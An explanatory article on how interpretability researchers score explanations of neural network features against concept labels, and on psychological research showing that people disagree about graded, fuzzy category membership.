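# Judging machine features against human concepts that are graded and fuzzy

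## What does it mean to judge a machine feature against a human concept?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are numbers, and nobody gives them a meaning in advance, but some of them rise and fall with things people have words for. For example, one number goes up when a picture contains a table lamp, and another when a text contains legal clauses. Much of the field consists of finding such numbers, labeling each with a word or phrase, and checking whether the label fits. The check compares the number with a human concept, so someone first has to decide where the concept applies.

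### Features and explanations

A *feature* is a number that researchers read out of a network and that may stand for something. Its value on a given input is its *activation*. The simplest feature is one neuron, but most neurons respond in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to describe. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons. Much current work on language models uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active features out of many.

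Suppose x is the list of numbers in one layer of a language model at one token (a word or piece of a word). In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set it out, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where the W's and b's are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x. The second penalises activity in h, so most entries of h end up at zero. Each entry of h is one feature. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with, fewer than 60 features are active at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

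Paulo and colleagues used a language model to write short descriptions of features, called *explanations*. For each feature, they gave the model 40 snippets, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens emphasised, and asked what the snippets had in common. One feature, here called the return feature, is active in snippets such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "and a return of responsibility", and is zero on nearly all other text. Its explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a note that these often signal a going back or a reversal. By their estimate, a million explanations cost about $200. That is far more than anyone will check by hand, so the checking has to be cheap too.

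In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a good explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. On this view, the phrase about directional movement is a good explanation if someone who knows only the phrase can tell which snippets activate the feature and which leave it at zero.

### Two lists and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues examined 19 published methods for scoring explanations and showed that they share one form, even though some use paid raters and photographs and others have a language model guess numbers for each word of a text. Almost all existing work fits this form, which compares two lists made from the same test inputs. The activation list, a, records the feature's activation on each input. The *concept labels*, c, record whether, or how far, the concept in the explanation applies to each input. The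 score is M(a, c), where the metric M measures how well the two lists match. An input may be a whole image or text, a single token, or a single pixel.

Several metrics need both lists in yes-or-no form. The usual conversion counts the top few percent of activations as "active" and everything below as "inactive", and rounds the labels at one half. If A is the set of inputs on which the feature is active and C the set to which the label says the concept applies, then:

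- *Recall* is |A ∩ C| / |A|: of the inputs that activate the feature, the share that carry the label.
- *Precision* is |A ∩ C| / |C|: of the inputs that carry the label, the share that activate the feature.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|: the inputs in both sets, divided by the inputs in at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate these with six pictures and an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Each of four candidate explanations gives a list of labels for the six pictures.

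| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neuron active?* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision gives "dog" a perfect score, because the neuron is active on every dog, even though "dog" leaves out the cat. Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score. Other metrics, such as correlation, can use the raw values without converting them to yes or no. Many commonly used metrics fail simple checks like the ones this example suggests.

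The example runs smoothly partly because the labels look obvious. With real features and thousands of inputs, they have to come from somewhere.

### Where the labels come from

The oldest large-scale source is annotated data. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden. Most of its images are labelled pixel by pixel, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as *cat*, *leg* and *black*. For each neuron in an image network, they marked the regions with the top 0.5% of activations and compared these with the labelled regions for every concept. They called the neuron a detector for a concept when the intersection over union (IoU) exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but they found that using a different one left the ranking of networks unchanged. They also pointed out that a neuron scores badly if it matches a good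 concept that Broden doesn't include.

Labels can also come from crowd workers, who typically look at the inputs that activate a feature most and say whether the explanation describes each one. The label for an input is the fraction of workers who said yes, so it can be 0.6 before it is rounded to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall, because nobody looks at the inputs that leave the feature inactive.

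Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced language models to this task in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Then, given only the explanation and a text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI, where the work was done, reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons and poor scores for the vast majority. The predictions take the place of concept labels, since a high predicted activation on a token amounts to a judgment that the concept is present there.

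Another approach starts from the explanation and generates inputs to fit it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) feeds the explanation to an image generator, labels the resulting pictures 1, and labels a control set of ordinary photographs 0. One of its scores is the share of generated–control pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. The paper tests this on output neurons of image classifiers, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. Correct class names scored 0.98 and 0.99 on two of the networks, while randomly chosen ones scored 0.47 and 0.44, close to chance. The method's weak point is the control set, because some of those photographs may well show the concept and are still labeled 0.

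By 2025 language models had become the usual source of labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), found that the most widespread automated test was to have a language model predict activations. Human evaluation was less common than in neighbouring fields. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this partly to its cost and to the difficulty of saying what a feature with several meanings "does".

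Two simpler versions from Paulo and colleagues are now standard. In *detection*, a language model gets the explanation and a set of snippets and predicts which snippets should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the return feature, detection means deciding whether "We needed to go back to" contains a word for directional movement or change. The label list consists entirely of the model's answers, with no human labels.

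Two papers from 2026 follow this pattern with variations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has two language models write descriptions and test each other's descriptions. *From Input to Output* uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to both write and judge the explanations, and its human check consists of ratings by two of the paper's authors.

There are reasons to be wary of the resulting scores apart from any question about concepts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation, and found that together these affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and found that snippets on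 which the feature was inactive tended to carry more marks than the others. A rule that only counts marks, given the number that inactive snippets carry, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive snippets) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen concludes that we can learn little about an explanation from the level of such a score, but not that published rankings of features are wrong.

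### Which list is the truth?

When a feature's activations and the concept labels disagree, it matters which counts as correct. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the truth and the labels as a prediction, a framing they call *simulation*. This fits the purpose they give for explanations. An explanation is a guess about how the feature responds, and the labels are what that guess implies for each input. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read OpenAI's explanations in the same way. Even among the neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained, they found a precision of 0.64, so roughly a third of the inputs that the explanation picked out failed to activate the neuron.

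One can also reverse the framing, treating the labels as the truth and asking how well the feature works as a classifier for the concept. Recall and precision then swap. For the pets neuron, "animal" would get a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, while its IoU would stay at 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice between the framings arbitrary, and it doesn't affect the value of a symmetric metric like IoU, but it does change how that value is interpreted. The bear that leaves the neuron inactive counts against the explanation "animal" in the first framing, and against the neuron, for failing to detect an animal, in the second.

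*Ground truth* means the answers taken as correct when something else is scored. Researchers mostly use the term for the labels, which does not fit the first framing well. Bau and colleagues describe Broden as a ground truth set. Feldhus and Kopf write of ground-truth concepts that come from Wikipedia's classes, classification datasets or annotators. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the truth in their definitions, but refer to "ground truth labels" when they describe their experiments. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies the method to a different type of language model, is more consistent and uses the term for the list derived from activations.

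Saying that an explanation predicts activations might be only loose wording, but it leaves out a step. A person or a model first has to decide whether the concept applies to each input, and those decisions are then compared with the activations. If a decision is mistaken, or another competent judge decides differently, the score changes. Because the metric has no term for label errors, the change looks like a fault in the explanation or the feature.

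In the pets example, the monkey is labeled 0 under "pet", but some people do keep monkeys. Changing that label to 1 lowers both the precision and the IoU of the correct explanation from 1 to 0.75, even though the neuron hasn't changed. The return feature has similar cases. One of the snippets that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate their method reads "The term 'regression' was". A reader who hears "going back" in "regression" might say that the snippet denotes directional movement or change, while one who thinks of statistics might say that it doesn't.

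In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues took human-written descriptions of neurons that one group of raters had accepted and showed them to a second group. The second group accepted between 76% and 91% of them, depending on the layer of the network. The raters were judging whether a phrase suited most of fifteen image patches, which should be easier to agree on than whether it suits a single awkward input. Scoring methods still give each input a label and treat it as a fact about that input, even though people may disagree about what the label should be.

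## How far do people agree on what belongs to a category?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people disagree about categories by asking questions such as whether an olive is a fruit or whether a rug is furniture. People who label test inputs for interpretability experiments answer similar questions, so these results give a first idea of how consistent concept labels can be.

### Definitions and typical examples

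Philosophers and psychologists long treated concepts as definitions. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* explains that a definition lists the features every member of a category must have, and anything with all of them is a member. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) gives an example from jury service in London. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew this. If any condition fails, the verdict is not guilty. Under such a definition, membership is all or nothing, so two people who know the rule and the facts should agree on what belongs.

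Early experiments used categories defined by rules. In 1956 Bruner, Goodnow and Austin showed students 81 pictures that varied on four dimensions and asked them to work out the rule that defined class A. Students generally found rules of the form "this feature and that one" the easiest to discover. Hampton suggests that people expect everyday concepts to follow such rules too, but few do. A dog that has lost a leg or stopped barking is still a dog, and the features that all dogs share, such as having blood and breathing, also belong to people. Wittgenstein had made the same point about games. Many involve competition, but solitaire doesn't, and no single feature is common to all games.

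Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was, a judgment now called typicality. In the order that Rosch and Mervis (1975) published for furniture, chair, table and desk come first, lamp and rug fall in the middle, and stove, picture and vase come last. For fruit, the order runs from orange and banana down to date and tomato. These ratings predict a good deal of other behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, they learn typical members first, and they tend to name the more typical item first in phrases such as "apples and lemons".

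Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is typical if it has features that are common in its category and few that are common in neighbouring ones. Robins fly, sing and nest in trees, as many birds do. Penguins do none of these things, and they swim with fin-like wings. To test the idea, they invented categories with arbitrary features. People learned the items with common features sooner and later rated them as more typical. In another experiment, people took longer to learn items that shared more features with a contrasting category. Since the categories were new, everyday familiarity with the items could not explain the results.

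People can agree that something belongs to a category even when it is not a typical member. Almost everyone agrees that penguins are birds, for example, though they are poor examples of birds. Whether a less typical member is also less of a member is disputed. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch described the theory as an account of the categories that a culture's language encodes at a particular time, not as a model of how adult speakers decide individual cases. To learn whether speakers agree on membership, researchers have to ask them for yes-or-no judgments.

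### The same question twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, studied agreement about category membership with 64 Princeton undergraduates. Thirty judged whether the first word belonged to the second in each of 540 pairs, such as *apple–fruit*, and repeated the task in a later session. Another 24 rated the typicality of each pair, and the remaining ten looked for pairs in which the two classes only overlapped.

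Later accounts differ on the gap between sessions and the number of items. Two research groups that adopted the design put the gap at four weeks or a month, while the Noba chapter gives two weeks. The students judged 540 pairs, but McCloskey and Glucksberg published data for 492, leaving out every pair that any of the ten checkers had marked as overlapping. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) re-analysed 482 of these, dropping the category of carpenter's tools because it had only ten items left.

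The students agreed with one another and gave consistent answers across sessions for highly typical members (*chair–furniture*) and unrelated items (*cucumber–furniture*). They disagreed more and changed their answers more often for moderately typical items, such as *bookends–furniture*. Across the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. The share of changed answers reached 22% on borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil.

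Agreement on individual items falls quickly as they become less typical of the category. In one run of seventeen items in the appendix to McCloskey and Glucksberg's paper, five had typicality ratings above 8.5 out of 10, and on each of these 2% to 5% of answers went against the majority. The other twelve had ratings between 6.4 and 8.3, and on these the figure ranged from 13% to 47%. Thirty students each answered twice, so 47% means a split of 32 answers to 28, and a majority label for such an item shows only which answer was more common.

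The 17% depends on how many items near the boundary the researchers include, so other sets of labels may have a different rate. Here they included many, since 324 of the 482 items in Hampton's re-analysis drew between 5% and 95% "yes" answers. The students also judged words such as "rug", which covers all rugs, whereas a labeler usually judges one particular picture or sentence, which may be easier or harder.

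Hampton had found the same kind of gradual boundary in a separate 1979 study, with no natural gap between members and nonmembers. People narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, but narrowly rejected sponges as utensils and tomatoes as vegetables.

The 1978 result has held up. In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) had 60 students in Chicago judge 24 items for each of eight categories, then repeat the task three to four weeks later. 19% of answers went against the majority, and 10% changed between sessions. Yet the proportion of "yes" answers for each item was extremely stable, with an average reliability of 0.99. If half of one group calls a tomato a fruit, about half of the next group will too, even though people within each group disagree. We can therefore infer little from a reliable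 average label about whether any two labelers would give the same answer.

*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people change their answers because they are guessing about things they don't know. Participants could put uncertain items into a "don't know" category. This made their remaining answers to factual questions more consistent over time, as expected if people know roughly what they don't know, but it did not do so for questions about concepts. Giving labelers an "unsure" button may therefore improve their consistency less than one would expect.

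### Different criteria and different cut-offs

Suppose one person says hiking is a sport and another says it isn't. They may agree that a sport is a strenuous activity and differ over whether hiking is strenuous enough. Or one may be thinking of physical effort and the other of rules and competition. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call the first kind of difference *vagueness* and the second *ambiguity*. Settling the criterion removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness, because people still have to decide how much effort is enough.

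People's answers across many items can show whether they use different criteria or apply the same one more or less strictly, which a single yes or no can't reveal. Suppose everyone judges activities by physical effort. Strict judges will accept fewer activities than lenient ones, but anyone who accepts darts will tend to accept hiking too, since hiking takes more effort. If some people consistently accept darts and reject hiking, they are probably using another criterion.

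Verheyen and Storms turned this reasoning into a statistical model. It divides people into groups that the researchers cannot observe directly, and gives the probability that person c, in group g, accepts item i as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_g(β_gi − θ_c))).

Here β_gi is how well the item meets the group's criterion, and θ_c is the person's cut-off. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. The positive number α_g sets how sharply the probability rises as the item passes the cut-off. The model represents ambiguity as groups that order the items differently, and vagueness as people within a group who have different cut-offs.

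As an invented example, let α be 1 in both groups. In the effort group, hiking has β = 1 and darts has β = −1, and in the rules group these values are swapped. Each group has one lenient student (θ = −1) and one strict student (θ = 1).

| Student | P(hiking is a sport) | P(darts is a sport) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, lenient | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Effort, strict | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Rules, lenient | 0.50 | 0.88 |
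| Rules, strict | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Hiking and darts both average 0.50 across the four students, but so would two activities that every student found equally doubtful. A pooled label of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether the judges are unsure or are answering different questions.

Verheyen and Storms fitted the model to the answers of 250 first-year students at Leuven, who had judged 24 items in each of eight categories. They tried sorting the students into one to five groups for each category. In four of the categories, including fish, sports and tools, the students split into two groups that gave weight to different attributes, so different cut-offs alone could not explain the disagreement.

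A person's own answers can also change over time. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019), Verheyen, White and Égré tested whether each person has a settled criterion by asking 60 students the same 132 questions twice, about a month apart. Three of the six categories were familiar, and three were ad hoc, meaning that people put them together for a purpose, such as Things You Rescue from a Burning House. Students changed 16% of their answers in the familiar categories and 19% in the ad hoc ones. There were only eight items on which no student changed their answer: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, for the burning house, people.

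When the researchers applied the mixture model to both sessions, it assigned 73% of the students to a different group the second time for at least one category. For sports, it did so for 14 of the 59 students who had changed any answer. The design raised these numbers, because Verheyen and colleagues chose categories that had already split in earlier studies, used mainly borderline items, and counted a move to or from "unknown" as a change. Even so, the switches are hard to explain if a person's criterion is fixed and only the cut-off varies. Someone who relabels a chess photograph a month later may have come to mean something else by "sport".

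When a word's average concreteness rating is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, people may have found it half concrete, or they may have been divided about it. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) examined the individual answers behind a large set of such ratings. Of the people who rated "discussion", 48% chose the midpoint, but 15% chose 1 and another 15% chose 5. A cluster analysis of 500 nouns with mid-scale averages sorted them into three groups of similar size, each with its own pattern of answers.

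People can disagree about an item even when they know that an official answer exists. In a follow-up to the 1998 re-analysis, Hampton let 20 students say that an item was "only technically" a member of a category or "technically not" one. For tadpole, shark, lamprey, stingray and seahorse, some students answered "only technically" a fish and others "technically not" a fish. Hampton thought that they might be using both answers just to mark a borderline case. They may instead have believed that biology settles the question without knowing what the answer is.

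### Goals, ideals and points of view

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a more general explanation for this instability, which is that people construct a version of a concept for the task at hand instead of retrieving a fixed one. Barsalou and Sewell asked people to take points of view such as that of a suburban housewife or a "redneck" farmer. Hampton and colleagues recount that this markedly changed the order of typicality within categories such as vehicles and foods.

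Barsalou also found that, for categories such as vehicles and weapons, people judge how good an example is partly by how well it serves the category's purpose, as well as by how closely it resembles the average member. He called standards based on purpose *ideals*. An extremely effective weapon can be an excellent example of a weapon even though most weapons are less effective. People who want different things from a category can therefore rank its members differently without being mistaken about the facts. In 1997 Medin and colleagues similarly found that taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance staff sorted the same trees in very different ways, each group along lines that mattered to its work.

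This suggests that people would agree more if they were told what the classification is for. Braisby and Franks argued that categories look vague largely because experimenters provide no context, so each person supplies their own. In their studies, people who took a sculptor's perspective gave more weight to appearance when deciding whether to call something an egg, which favours an Easter egg, while a biologist's perspective favoured a scrambled egg.

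In 2006, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested whether giving people a purpose for classifying things would make them agree more. One group of 20 students classified fish and insects for a government agency that monitored the environment, a second did so for an internet news group, and a third was given no purpose. Other categories had different scenarios, such as tax rules for furniture and a library index for sports. Stating a purpose did not generally reduce disagreement between students or make them more consistent over time. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but an earlier study by Hampton and Dubois, which used elaborate scenarios, had also found little or no effect. Taken with the egg studies, this suggests that context can move a category's boundary without making it sharper. Researchers who respond to inconsistent labels by writing longer instructions could get different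 labels but about as much disagreement as before.

### How many versions of "finch" are there?

The mixture studies sort people into a few groups per category. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), tried to estimate how many versions of a common concept exist in the whole population. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and made 36 comparisons of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every comparison came up twice.

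People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, which gave the researchers a measure of how noisy the answers were. They then grouped people by their whole pattern of answers, using a method that prefers few groups and adds another only if it explains the answers well enough to be worth the complication. A sample will miss some rare versions of a concept, as a naturalist's net misses rare species, so the researchers borrowed an estimator from ecology. In its simplest form, with n people in the sample, it is

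estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found, f₁ the number with one person in them and f₂ the number with two. If a sample of 90 people contained eight groups, four of them with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 12. Many groups of one are a sign that more remain unseen. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants.

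The paper also reports that agreement between two people picked at random averaged only 50%. With two possible answers, two random members of a large group will agree at least half the time however opinion is divided, so 50% is the lowest possible rate. Yet the paper gives values as low as 33% for some concepts, which cannot be simple rates of matching answers. The contrast with the 88% is still good evidence that people differ more from one another than from themselves, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Disagreement about similarity also doesn't imply disagreement about membership. Two people might disagree about whether a finch is more like a salmon or a seal and still agree on exactly which birds are finches.

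On every trial the participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them, and they overestimated. Labelers who think their own answer is the common one have no reason to flag it as doubtful. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews evidence of low agreement when people judge membership, rate typicality, list examples or give definitions, and even experts in a field disagree on definitions. The paper also cites Johns (2024), who built separate statistical models of word meaning from the writing of individual Reddit users and found that the models matched one another poorly.

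### Concepts with little room for dispute

Even the vaguest category has clear cases, and nobody in the 2019 study wavered over whether a hammer is a tool. Some everyday categories also have clearer boundaries than others. When Hampton offered the "technically" options, 92% of the answers about birds were still a plain "member" or "non-member", compared with 73% for fish and 70% for vehicles. These percentages partly depend on which items were on each list, and the bird list may have had fewer puzzling ones.

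People should agree most about categories that have exact definitions, such as *rectangle* and *prime number*. Hampton also includes many scientific and legal terms in this group, as well as official categories such as marital status. Labels for "this number is prime" can be right or wrong in a sense that doesn't apply to labels for "this is furniture". But few everyday words have such definitions, and even a technical term can have a looser meaning in conversation.

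Definitions can also change, or include criteria that do not always occur together. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on new criteria for planets, and Pluto no longer met them. The linguist George Lakoff pointed out that "mother" combines several criteria, including supplying the genes, giving birth and raising the child. Usually one woman meets them all, but when different women meet different criteria, it may not be obvious who the mother is.

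Kinship terms have some of the clearest rules for membership. A woman is a grandmother if and only if she is the mother of a parent. Whether she is a *typical* grandmother depends on things like white hair, a rocking chair and a habit of baking cookies, and people can disagree about that without doubting that she is a grandmother.

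## Is a more typical member of a category more of a member?

A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, but that doesn't necessarily make it more of a bird. According to Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, most researchers once took typicality ratings as evidence that membership in all categories is a matter of degree. If they were right, typicality ratings would be convenient concept labels for features, since activations also vary by degrees.

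### Graded ratings for odd and even numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this reasoning on categories with exact membership. They used four categories from earlier typicality studies (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that supposedly have strict definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

Their first experiment repeated Rosch's rating procedure, and people gave graded ratings in all eight categories. Kalish cites the case of 34, which gets a low rating as an example of an even number although it is as even as 2. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a good example, in the exact categories as well as the others. In the third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They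 judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but then gave graded ratings for their members anyway.

People give graded ratings and respond faster to good examples even when everyone accepts that membership in the category is all or nothing. Finding the same pattern for fruit therefore does not show that some things are only partly fruit. It also does not show that fruit has an exact boundary, because people give graded ratings for both kinds of category. People disagree about what counts as fruit, and change their minds, when asked directly, which is better evidence that the category is fuzzy.

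Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines membership and a procedure for identifying members quickly. For "grandmother", the core would be the kinship rule, and the procedure would use cues such as grey hair. They were not satisfied with this account in general, and argued that lists of attributes are too limited to describe mental categories. Still, the distinction explains why a cue that helps people identify members quickly can be unreliable for deciding membership. De Vries (2018), in *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes*, points out that 12 is very similar to 11 and 21 but is not odd at all.

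### Asking about typicality and membership separately

Kalish had 19 students rate the same items twice, first for typicality and then for membership. The scale had seven graded steps and an absolute answer at each end, such as "not at all a bird" and "completely a bird". For the category "female", whose items included waitress and policewoman, about 80% of the membership answers were absolute, compared with 46% of the typicality answers. People can therefore tell the two questions apart, at least for some categories.

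For animals and artifacts (things people make), the students gave significantly more graded membership answers than for females. Forty percent of the answers about whether a penguin is a bird were graded, against fewer than 10% for a hummingbird. This counts against treating the penguin as an undisputed case. However, the students had just rated the penguin's typicality, and Kalish could not rule out that this influenced their next answer. The procedure also produces some graded answers when none are expected, including the remaining fifth of the answers about females.

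A second study replaced the rating scales with disputes. Twenty other students read about pairs of people who disagreed over what to call an unusual object or animal, and said whether some fact would have to prove one of them wrong. Few students thought a dispute about a square or an odd number could be left open, but most disputes about terms like "red" or "friendly" could be. Animals and artifacts fell in between. For instance, 42% allowed disagreement over whether a strange animal was a lizard, and 20% over whether one was a dog. In pilot work, many of those who allowed disagreement about animals reasoned that the two people might be using different criteria. So at least part of the apparent gradedness could come from ambiguity between criteria that each give a definite answer.

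### The case for two quantities

An item's degree of membership in a category runs from 0 for a clear nonmember to 1 for a clear member. Robins and penguins are both indisputably birds, so both have a membership of 1, but robins are more typical. *On typicality and vagueness* (Osherson and Smith, 1997) argues that typicality and degree of membership have different psychological bases. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) sets out Osherson and Smith's arguments and then replies to them.

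Osherson and Smith also argued that T, unlike M, may have no upper limit. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is an even better example of a *red apple* than of an *apple*. If it is also round and shiny, it is a still better example of a *round shiny red apple*, and one can keep adding adjectives. The more aggressive and hateful a person is, the better an example of a bully they are, with no obvious limit.

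In *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995), Kamp and Partee reached a similar position through logic. Fuzzy logic assigns statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. If "a tomato is a fruit" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "a tomato is not a fruit", and the contradiction "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit" is also half true. Kamp and Partee wanted contradictions to be false however vague the words are.

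Their solution uses *supervaluation*, which considers every permissible way of drawing an exact line through the borderline cases. Wherever the line falls, the tomato is on one side of it, so the contradiction is always false. The degree of membership M is then the proportion of these lines that put the item inside the category. Suppose that men between 170 and 180 cm are borderline cases of "tall". A man of 172 cm counts as tall only if the line falls between 170 and 172 cm, which is a fifth of the range, so his M is 0.2. Everyone above 180 cm has an M of 1, whether they are 185 or 210 cm. M therefore cannot explain why some clear members are better examples than others, so typicality needs a separate account.

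Kamp and Partee classified concepts by whether they are vague, whether they have a prototype, and whether the prototype decides what belongs. De Vries gives these examples:

| | No prototype | Prototype doesn't decide membership | Prototype decides membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague** | tall | adolescent | red, chair |
| **Exact** | odd number | grandmother, bird | none |

"Tall" has no prototype because, however tall a thing is, something taller is possible. "Bird" has an exact boundary on the view that having bird DNA makes something a bird.

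People readily rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, which seems to conflict with the claim that "odd number" has no prototype. De Vries's experiments on nouns such as "genius" suggest how both could be true. Einstein seems the perfect genius partly because people know of him and have feelings about him, but resemblance to Einstein does not predict who else counts as a genius. People may prefer 2 to 34 as an example of an even number for a similar reason, although de Vries did not test numbers.

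### The threshold model

Hampton agrees that T and M are different quantities. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, likewise accept that robins and ostriches are equally birds. What Hampton disputes is that T and M must therefore come from different sources. Both could depend on how similar an item is to the category's prototype:

T = t(similarity) and M = m(similarity).

Both functions rise or stay level as similarity increases, but t can keep rising after m has levelled off at 1. Hampton compares this to a teacher who gives the same work both a grade and a pass or fail. Two students can both pass even though one did much better.

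For m, Hampton uses the cumulative normal curve. If s is the item's similarity, θ the average threshold for membership and σ the spread of thresholds across people and occasions, then

M = Φ((s − θ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Someone says "yes" when the item's similarity exceeds the threshold they are using at that moment, so M is the proportion of thresholds that fall below s.

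As an illustration with invented similarities, let θ = 5 and σ = 1, and let T simply equal s.

| | Similarity (= T) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 9 | 1.00 |
| Penguin | 7.5 | 0.99 |
| Bat | 4 | 0.16 |

Typicality (T) is 1.5 lower for the penguin than for the robin, but membership (M) is less than 0.01 lower. Close to the threshold, a smaller difference in similarity changes M much more, from 0.69 for an item at 5.5 to 0.31 for one at 4.5. This answers Osherson and Smith's first argument, because two items can differ clearly in typicality and hardly at all in membership even when one scale determines both.

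The penguin's 0.99 is still not 1, however. With this curve M never quite reaches either end, so a mountain would be furniture to some minute degree just because both are physical objects. Hampton thinks that people would reject this, and offers another curve that does reach 0 and 1. It sets M to 0 below a lower limit L and to 1 above an upper limit H. Between them,

M = 2[(s − L)/(H − L)]² up to the midpoint, and M = 1 − 2[(H − s)/(H − L)]² above it.

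With L = 3 and H = 7, the robin and the penguin both have an M of exactly 1, and the bat has 0.125.

The model also avoids Kamp and Partee's contradictions, because someone judging a tomato on a particular occasion uses one threshold, and the tomato cannot be both above and below it. Hampton adds that the supervaluation account does not explain why some borderline items are better candidates for a category like fruit than others. For "tall", any permissible line that includes one man must also include every taller man. Fruit has no measurement like height, yet people consistently accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins and olives. Hampton sees no source for this order except similarity, which Kamp and Partee had hoped to keep out of membership.

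Some evidence suggests that people respect an order when a single dimension supplies it. In a study of colours on the boundary between blue and purple, Hampton and two colleagues found only 8 violations of the order in nearly 6,000 trials. But Hampton also mentions an unpublished study in which people judged two borderline items from an everyday category at the same time, and the two answers were effectively independent. As with hiking and darts, different thresholds alone cannot explain this. People must also vary in how they think of the items or the category, which the model allows for but the simple curve leaves out.

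### How well typicality predicts membership

The 1978 data on category judgments allow a direct test, because one group of students rated typicality and another answered yes or no. If both judgments rest on the same similarity, the share of "yes" answers should rise with typicality along an S-shaped curve. In the 1998 re-analysis, Hampton found that it did. After a correction for differences between the category lists, the best-fitting curve was

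Φ⁻¹(share of "yes") = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. This puts the average threshold at about 5.1 on the ten-point typicality scale and the spread at about 1.75, so the real curve rises more gradually than the one in the bird example. For an item with a rating of 7.5, it predicts 91% "yes" answers.

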